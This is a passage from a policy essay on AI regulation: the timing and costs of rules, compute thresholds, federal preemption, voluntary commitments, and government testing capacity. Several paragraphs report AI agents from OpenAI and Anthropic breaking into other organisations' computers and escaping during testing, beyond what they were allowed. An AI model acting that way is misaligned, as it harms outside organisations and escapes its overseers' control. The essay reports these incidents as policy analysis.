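Lawmakers who act early can also guess wrong. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. They also warn that rules are harder to change than people expect, so a bad early guess can last. These few examples were selected, so they don't show how early rules have usually turned out,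 and someone who favours early rules could choose others.

Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers release new versions quickly, nobody can easily see how the systems work, and the same system spreads across many industries. The speed of releases matters most for timing, because a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will be regulating models that companies have already replaced.

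The dilemma is weaker for some rules than for others. A government has to know which models are dangerous before it can ban them, but it needs to know much less to make companies disclose their safety tests and report accidents. Those disclosures then give it the information it lacked. Collingridge preferred to keep decisions flexible or reversible instead of trying to predict every harm. Winter and Bullock would build up the government's capacity to regulate but hold off on most rules for now.

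### Rules that cost more than they protect

Whether a safety rule is worth its cost depends heavily on how bad the accident it guards against would be, so people who agree on the cost can still disagree about the rule. A draft bill in Congress, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Suppose a rule costs companies $50 million a year. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the rule has to cut its yearly chance by 5 percentage points to pay for itself. If the accident would cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough.

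Two past cases give some support to the worry about excessive regulation. According to Chesterman, one of the main results of the 2001 US restrictions on stem-cell research was that American researchers fell behind those abroad. Winter and Bullock, who want some government oversight of AI, concede that regulation kept nuclear power from being cheap and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. But those rules targeted different dangers from those of AI, so while the cases show that heavy regulation can do serious harm, they don't establish that AI regulation does.

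The best official evidence of excess comes from the European Union. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Companies were supposed to use detailed technical standards to work out how to comply, but neither the standards nor the national authorities that would check compliance were ready on time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says these delays led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The regulation also softens a duty to train staff in AI, partly because that duty burdened smaller companies.

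That is a notable admission from the legislators who wrote the Act, though they did not quantify the burden. It also suggests that companies struggled because the EU had not finished the supporting work, which is a different problem from overly strict duties. A government could avoid it by publishing the standards before the duties take effect.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that replacing state AI laws with a federal one would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. So around 94 percent of the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption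 and how much adoption raises productivity. The estimate doesn't measure what companies spend on lawyers, tests or paperwork.

Claims about investment also rest mostly on argument. Winter and Bullock point to how far Europe's technology industry has fallen behind America's. Regulation may be one reason, but Europe and America also differ in capital markets, energy prices and languages, and a simple comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of regulation.

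The cost argument is weakest against laws that cover only the largest AI developers. The draft bill in Congress, for example, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can easily afford to write a safety plan. The cost argument is stronger against laws that cover everyone who uses AI in hiring or lending, because many of those businesses are small.

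### Rules that come too late

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because its standards were unfinished. Duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts were due to start on 2 August 2027 and now start on 2 August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force.

The delay has a lasting effect, because the duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the EU judges whether a system was already on the market by its type and model. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling new copies of the same design for years without meeting the duties. This gives companies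 a reason to launch just before the start date and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make it safer.

A rule can also take effect too late in a model's development. The AI Act mainly covers models on the market, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Some legal experts think the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the outlet that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the companies challenge that interpretation, a court may have to decide.

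Even on the Commission's reading, the law starts to apply after the escape, when the damage may already be done. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that governments should intervene before companies develop potentially dangerous systems, because safety tests become less relevant once a system acts in new situations. Intervening that early raises Collingridge's dilemma again, since the earlier a government acts, the less it knows about what it is stopping.

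Late regulation does more damage in some areas than in others. If an unregulated hiring tool discriminates, courts can order compensation for at least some of the victims, and the employer can stop using the tool. But once copies of a dangerous model are spreading online, nobody can recall them.

### Counting operations to find danger

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most dangerous models need a way to identify them. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", which places extra duties on its developer. California's 2025 law on frontier models and the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, both set their thresholds at 10^26.

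Compute has real advantages as a proxy for danger. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity, and small companies can't afford enough to reach the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a capability needs C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it needs C / r^t operations after t years. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, this gives:

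| Years from now | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

Both rates are assumptions, and the real rate varies with the task. At either rate, a model with this capability drops below the California threshold almost immediately. It stays above the EU's lower threshold for slightly more than two years at the threefold rate, but for only one year at the tenfold rate.

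A strong model can already fall below these thresholds, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. Training it took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. Even if every chip had run at an H100's full speed, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. Training runs usually achieve well under half of full speed, which would put V3 below the EU's threshold too.

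Training compute also leaves out other sources of capability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or run a finished model for longer on each problem. Neither adds much to the training compute counted under the law.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, so the law gradually covers ordinary models that are far behind the frontier. A single threshold can't serve every purpose for long, because lawmakers need to raise it over time to track the most advanced models but lower it to catch a specific capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

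Governments could test what each model can do instead of relying on a compute threshold, but they would need to be able to run or check the tests, and someone would have to decide which models to test. Compute could still serve as a first filter. The AI Act partly works this way, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and a company can argue that a model above it isn't one. This flexibility only helps if officials identify the risky models in time.

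American bills and laws often add a revenue test, so a company with little revenue could build something dangerous from an open-weight model and escape duties that apply only to large developers.

### Rules shaped by the firms they bind

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over a rule that it serves them more than the public. The risk is high in AI because companies know far more about their models than officials do. Lawmakers have to ask developers which tests are practical, and a developer can honestly recommend the ones it already runs. Large companies can also benefit from expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

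Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors. Legislators amended the bill after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, the AI developer Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect confidential information. Legislators also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and stated that private citizens can't sue under the law.

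The delay and the ban on private lawsuits benefit AI companies, but that isn't enough to show regulatory capture. The report doesn't say which group asked for them, and the bill kept its most demanding requirement, the audit. A company's advice can also improve a law, for example by helping to prevent auditors from leaking a model's design, which would make everyone less safe. Better evidence would be a final text that matched a company's draft, or duties that every large developer already met.

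Technology companies lobby hard, but they have also lost several important fights. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Regulatory capture can also come later, through enforcement. If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the contract. The draft bill in Congress would reduce this risk by requiring auditors to hold a licence, but the developer would still hire them.

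### Conflicting rules and federal preemption

The White House objects to state AI laws mainly because it thinks there are too many. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, warned in March of "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131, about 12 percent. Many of those laws cover separate subjects, such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance, so their number is a poor measure of how much they conflict.

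Some state laws place conflicting demands on companies. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. When two states set different standards, a company can usually follow the stricter one everywhere, but if one state requires what another forbids, it has to build two products or leave a market. Schruers argues that such conflicts hurt smaller businesses most.

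For developers of frontier models, however, the patchwork looks fairly orderly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have "substantially harmonized" their laws. The law firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because companies will run their best models there as well as elsewhere. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the independent audit as the main difference, but a company can get the audit in Illinois without breaking California's rules.

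Federal preemption (displacing state law with federal law) could remove the remaining conflicts, but Congress hasn't passed it. The administration has pursued it without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides state laws that conflict with it.

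Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says that no president or agency has the power to erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Lawsuits may still affect state laws before any judge rules. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

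The White House asked Congress in March to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. States would keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan followed with a draft bill in June. It would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years in exchange for federal rules, including an audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

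Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is stronger if the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, since it would then fall 27-fold over the three years. A state that saw a new danger in the first year could do nothing about it until the ban ended. Most of the federal duties would have expired at the same time, so if Congress had failed to renew them, companies would have had neither set of rules.

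Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since been rewriting it. Her November outline calls for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may continue without Obernolte. Her party won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, which improves the bill's chances in the House, but Trump could still veto it.

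A federal floor lets states add stronger protections if the federal law is weak, but it gives companies little of the uniformity they want. Courts would also have to decide whether a state law that demands fewer audits but faster accident reports is "more protective". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Each new state law gains officials and advocates who will defend it, so regulation becomes entrenched much as technology does.

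### Three approaches at the end of 2026

By December 2026 the EU had binding rules with large fines, several US states had narrower laws, and the US federal government relied mainly on promises from companies.

| | Main duties on leading developers | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, risk reduction, outside testing, incident reports | The Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Applies to general-purpose models; high-risk duties delayed |
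| California, New York, Illinois | Published plans for managing catastrophic risks; an independent audit in Illinois | In Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation | California's applies; the others start in January 2027, with Illinois' audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty | Signed in September 2026 |

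The Commission gained most of its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents in the autumn. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests for information, and it hasn't fined either company.

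These questions are the best available evidence of what mandatory reporting achieves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and she had learned of some from the press, according to the Portuguese outlet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case a duty to report can't produce the missing information.

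State laws require more planning than reporting. The Illinois law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The framework also covers how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models, so the law applies earlier than a rule that starts at the point of sale.

It is much harder to tell whether any of these laws makes AI safer. California's law has applied for less than a year, and the main duties in New York and Illinois haven't started. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. The same few companies also operate under every set of rules, so researchers have no unregulated group to compare them with.

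Voluntary commitments have had more time to show results. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks and be open with governments about them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several have published frameworks for managing these risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should behave. Companies seem willing to disclose a good deal without a law requiring it.

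Voluntary commitments are less reliable when keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise to pause matters most in that situation, because companies are most tempted to take risks when competitors are close.

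A reasonable defence of the change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while a careless one continues. But this is also the standard argument for a binding rule, which would stop both companies, though not a competitor in another country.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to have an outside auditor, which Illinois will require by law. But a company that breaks its promise under the accord faces only bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The accord did take effect much faster than a law would, and it covers companies in all 50 states.

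### The case for light rules and the case for binding ones

Supporters of light rules point to how often governments have misjudged new technologies. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry develop voluntary standards, but doesn't require approval for each new product. Fraud and discrimination remain illegal when someone uses AI to commit them. On this view, over-regulation is especially dangerous because nobody sees the medicine or business that a rule prevented, so voters never punish the politicians responsible. Sacks adds that state rules could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", which would let other countries set the terms.

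People who want binding rules reply that existing law mostly applies after harm has been done, and that companies under competitive pressure will cut corners even if their leaders would prefer not to. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said the White House's plan would leave the AI industry as "the Wild West". Fiefia argues that states acted because Congress hadn't, and that federal lawmakers can learn from their experiments. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

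Much of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. Winter and Bullock point out that support for a hands-off approach usually depends on doubting that AI will be transformative. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where many people think governments regulated power stations too heavily but almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI is more like the internet, governments can correct mistakes as they appear, and regulating late does fairly little harm. But if some models could do as much damage as a weapon, waiting for the first accident could be disastrous.

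The case for strict rules also assumes that officials can recognise a dangerous model in advance, and the compute thresholds suggest that they will often get this wrong. Requiring companies to report accidents and publish safety plans depends much less on that ability, and Obernolte and Trahan, who are from opposite parties, have both backed such duties. Agreement is harder on the power to stop a model. An unnecessary order to halt a model could deprive a company of its market and the public of a useful product, whereas an unnecessary reporting rule wastes some staff time.

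## What can a government underinvest in?

A law that makes AI companies report accidents achieves little if no official can tell which reports matter. Rules, emergency orders and talks with rivals all depend on state capacity, which is the staff, money, information, legal powers and technical means a government uses to carry out its decisions. The shortage of export inspectors is one of several gaps in that capacity.

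Governments can spend too little on people who understand and test AI models, on using AI in their own agencies, on public research, or on the electricity and computing capacity that AI needs. A country can have plenty of one and little of another. The United States houses 74.4 percent of the world's compute, and private companies own almost 94 percent of that, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers. The federal office that tests AI models, by contrast, gets about $10 million a year.

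### People who can test a model

Egan and her co-authors want the government to build three capacities. Situational awareness means knowing what new models can do and what that implies for national security. Policy agility is the ability to change the rules quickly when the evidence changes. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong.

Governments struggle to gain awareness because most of the expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, which share information with them voluntarily. Egan and colleagues expect those arrangements to weaken as the companies have more to lose by being open. They want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing before it is needed, and Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Existing whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal activity, so it may not cover an engineer who reports that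 a model can help design a virus.

The testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings, which matters when a test involves weapons knowledge that the government won't share with a company. Without such testers, officials have to rely on a company's own account of what its model can do.

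CAISI's budget has barely changed since it opened. Egan and colleagues estimate it at $10–20 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Part of the uncertainty comes from a $10 million award from a federal modernisation fund, which agencies usually have to repay within five years. In a letter asking for more funding, members of the US House of Representatives (2026) said Congress had given CAISI $10 million for 2026, out of $1.85 billion for NIST.

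NIST's total, which looks like a large increase, includes $663 million for projects that members of Congress had picked. Without those, NIST's budget grew by about 2 percent, to $1.18 billion, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). For 2027, the president asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's overall budget by 28 percent. CAISI's extra money would pay for tests on cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for promoting American AI abroad.

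Proposals for the right amount differ by a factor of five:

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI under a House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte | $20 million |
| CAISI under the president's request for 2027 | $28 million |
| CAISI under the CNAS proposal | $59.2 million |
| CAISI's real needs, in Obernolte's view | nearly $100 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | about $88 million |

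Obernolte proposed writing the $100 million into his bill but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The CNAS figure is a good estimate of what an office of 100 people would cost: $34.2 million for staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute. But CNAS assumed the staff size, so its estimate doesn't show that 100 people would be enough.

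It also shows why more funding alone won't fill the jobs. CNAS assumes the enlarged CAISI would pay a salary of $190,000, just below the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a post on its own evaluation team. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that he wants experts to come for temporary "tours of duty", which may attract people who would not accept lower pay for a whole career.

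### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with far more money. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The science department, DSIT, says AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would fund AISI for almost two years at its current budget.

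The test counts don't show that CAISI does as much as AISI with a fraction of the money, because 40 is a count of evaluations and 30 is a count of models, and testers can evaluate one model several times. The documents that companies publish with their models are more informative. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This could understate CAISI's work, since some of its findings may be secret. But Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which probably affects how much they find.

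CAISI also lacks authority. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments. The next director resigned after a few months. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

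The White House plans to bring three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politicians will soften its findings. Kratsios's own office isn't well placed to take on more work. Its budget has stayed at $8 million since 2025, and the president requested the same amount for 2027, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

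Extra money would let CAISI test more models, but it wouldn't make anyone act on the results. Congress and the public won't see those results while the publishing ban lasts.

### Changing a rule in time

Policy agility costs little compared with testing, because most of it is planning. Egan and colleagues propose a standing group of agencies, led jointly by Kratsios's office and the National Security Council, that would keep plans ready for specific dangers and report regularly to Congress. They cite the 9/11 Commission, which found that agencies already had the intelligence they needed to anticipate the attacks but had not put it together.

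Governments also need to keep their legal powers in force. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies when national defence requires it, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their models. The act's most recent authorisation lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later.

A government can act quickly without being well informed. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, and that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The decision may have been right, but a government gains little from the ability to act quickly if it doesn't use its own test results.

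### Agencies that lag the companies they oversee

Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a government can underinvest in its own use of AI. As companies hand more work to AI, they can do more and act faster. An agency that still works without AI then has more to check, less time to check it, and a weaker grasp of the systems involved. Eventually companies take important actions that no regulator understands. Vaintrob suggests, for example, that the Bureau of Industry and Security could use AI to monitor compliance with export controls automatically.

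A fixed delay in adopting AI becomes more serious when the technology improves quickly. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, and an agency always uses tools that are a year old. When companies' tools can handle tasks that take a person four hours, the agency's can handle one-hour tasks. A year later, the companies' tools can handle sixteen-hour tasks and the agency's can handle four-hour tasks. The gap has grown from three hours to twelve, although the companies' tools still handle tasks four times as long.

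According to Vaintrob, the causes are that government has few technical staff, slow and complicated procurement, old computer systems and scattered data, and that officials gain little if a new tool works but risk blame if it fails.

Her evidence that the US government is behind is suggestive but indirect. Private-sector job advertisements were four times more likely to involve AI than public-sector ones, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that do most of the regulating had very little. All of this evidence dates from early 2025 or before, when use was already rising. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

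Vaintrob thinks that waiting to adopt AI increases the risk of haste. An agency that has put off adoption for years may have to do it in weeks during a crisis, with no experienced staff and less power to bargain with suppliers. Starting early gives officials time to test tools on work where mistakes do little harm. She doesn't conclude that agencies should adopt AI as fast as possible, because adoption has risks too. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could influence its decisions or reach its confidential data, and an agency might rely on a system that fails in a situation nobody tested.

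Adoption could also weaken supervision, since the government often buys AI from the companies it is supposed to supervise. Britain's new biosecurity programme has £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The companies' offer may be generous and useful, but a government that comes to depend on it will find it harder to restrict either company. It would help to separate the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, and to be able to switch suppliers.

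It isn't clear how much a regulator needs to use AI to supervise it. Inspectors can judge whether a factory is safe without running one. The case for adoption is strongest when officials have too much work, such as when companies use AI to produce far more filings than officials can read. For judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, having a few dozen expert testers probably matters more than giving every official a chatbot.

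### Research that companies have little reason to do

Public research funding supports ideas and people whose benefits no single company would capture. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind today's models, came out of federally funded university laboratories. Federal spending on AI research has been flat for four years at around $3.3 billion a year. At 3 percent inflation, four years of flat funding would reduce its buying power by about 11 percent.

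The shortage is clearest in computing. Academics who have any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. This limits work on making models secure and understanding how they reach their answers, work that may never earn a company much. It also limits how many outsiders can check companies' claims and how many students learn to work with large models.

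The government has started to respond. The National AI Research Resource, which opened in 2024, gives researchers computing capacity, software and data. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a centre at UC San Diego and UT Austin to run it (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier, the NSF had launched a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

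If ten hubs split that money equally and spent all of it on chips at $30,000 each, every hub would get about 330 chips. That would transform the work of someone who has eight, but it is a sixth of the number DeepSeek used to train V3, and the hubs would have no money left for electricity or staff.

The president's 2027 budget again proposes cuts at the NSF and NIST, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026. Even when Congress restores the money, a laboratory that doesn't learn its budget until months into the year can't easily promise a student four years of funding.

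Companies now do most of the research at the frontier, with budgets no university could match. This is a good argument against paying universities to train rival frontier models, but a much weaker one against more public funding for research on security and on how models work, because the results help everyone and the discoverer can't charge for them.

### Power, chips and data centres

Public spending on infrastructure does the most good when many users share what it builds. A company will pay for its own data centre, but it has little reason to pay for a stronger electricity grid that its competitors and the nearest town will also use. The Atlantic Council says the ageing US grid needs modernising to meet demand from data centres. Without that work, companies may have chips they can't power, or households may compete with data centres for scarce electricity.

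The United States government has little reason to buy chips for general use, because American companies already own so many. The British government has taken on more of this spending itself. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The October Budget added £140 million for the unit that backs those companies and promised tests that strategic data centres would have to meet, including on their contribution to local communities, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

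### Turning discoveries into security

A country could invest heavily in research and computing and still gain little security from them. According to Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), which RAND posted in December, private companies and universities will make most of the important discoveries, often with commercial AI models, and those discoveries will soon reach America's rivals. The government therefore has only a short time to benefit from knowing about a discovery first. In that time, officials need to spot the discovery, judge what it means for security, and develop and deploy something based on it. The article calls this ability a "conversion machine".

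For example, in October 2026 two cybersecurity firms used AI to find vulnerabilities in PHP, the software behind an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. Governments and companies shut down sites on 22 October as they rushed to protect themselves. Attackers and defenders could both use the discovery, so its value to a country depended on how quickly that country's institutions repaired their systems.

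The United States has been cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps with such repairs. CISA has lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025, and the president proposed cutting its budget by another $707 million for 2027, according to MeriTalk. The administration says the cuts remove waste and return the agency to its core mission. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the same budget increases spending on AI and quantum research. If the Foreign Affairs argument is right, this combination could leave the country with more discoveries and less ability to use them.

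The argument depends on discoveries spreading quickly. If a company could keep a breakthrough secret for years, being first would matter more and slow institutions would do less harm. The article also accepts that leading the technology is essential, so its argument is a reason to worry about a budget that funds only research or only agencies.

### Spending too much, or on the wrong things

Governments can also waste money on AI, and some of the most popular projects carry the greatest risk of waste. Chips lose value quickly. The H200, which Washington argued over for much of 2026, was already two generations old. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on chips, and the same money buys 40 percent more computing power each year. Four years later, the same capacity would cost about $260 million. If planning and construction take two years, the chips will have lost about half their value, measured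 this way, before anyone uses them.

A national computer can also have too few users. The building and chips cost about the same whether the machine is busy or idle, so each useful hour costs about four times as much at a quarter of capacity as at full capacity. Researchers may lack the data or programming help they need, or may find a commercial cloud easier to use. A government can reduce this risk by renting capacity first and building only once it has seen steady demand. The shortage of chips in American universities suggests that a new machine would have users there, but it would still need staff to support them.

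A government that subsidises private data centres may be paying for ones that companies would have built anyway. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A subsidy of $1 billion would cover about twelve hours of that spending. It might persuade a company to build in one region instead of another, which helps the region, but it is unlikely to change how much the industry builds. If chips are scarce, a government that buys its own may take them from another buyer in the same country. If private investment turns out to be a bubble, a government that invested alongside the companies will share the losses.

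None of this is a strong argument against spending on testers. If Congress gave CAISI the full $59.2 million and advanced AI never arrived, the country would have lost less than a tenth of that $1 billion. A stronger grid costs much more, but it lasts for decades and also serves factories, homes and electric cars.

### What money can fix quickly

A government with money can rent computing power within weeks. It can add to research grants through agencies that already award them, or hire experts through an organisation it already works with. The non-profit MITRE Corporation, for example, runs a federal cybersecurity research centre for the Commerce Department, and CNAS suggests the department also use the centre to find AI specialists. Outside experts can't replace government staff for everything, because much of the most sensitive work is classified.

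Permanent staff take time to hire and train. An agency has to create the post, find someone willing to accept the salary and, for classified work, wait for a security clearance. A new tester then has to learn the work and earn the companies' trust. Procurement is also slow, and an agency with old computer systems may have to replace them before it can use a new AI tool safely. Vaintrob recommends faster hiring and clearances, standard contracts, and letting one agency rely on another's approval of a product. These changes cost little, but governments have to make them before the need is urgent.

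Even money that the government has approved can arrive slowly. The $10 million modernisation award for CAISI dates from July 2024, but by November 2025 less than 60 percent of it had reached NIST. Congress finished the 2026 budget at the end of January, four months into the fiscal year. In June 2026, NIST officials were already looking ahead to their request for the fiscal year starting in October 2027, so a need they discovered that summer could wait more than a year for regular funding.

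A government can lose staff much faster than it can hire them, as CISA's losses show. This is a reason to start early on work that costs little but takes a long time, such as recruitment, clearances and procurement rules. Delaying chip purchases is less risky for a government that is unsure when advanced AI will come, because it can rent chips at short notice and the ones it buys later will be better.

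## What if a crisis comes and the government cannot respond?

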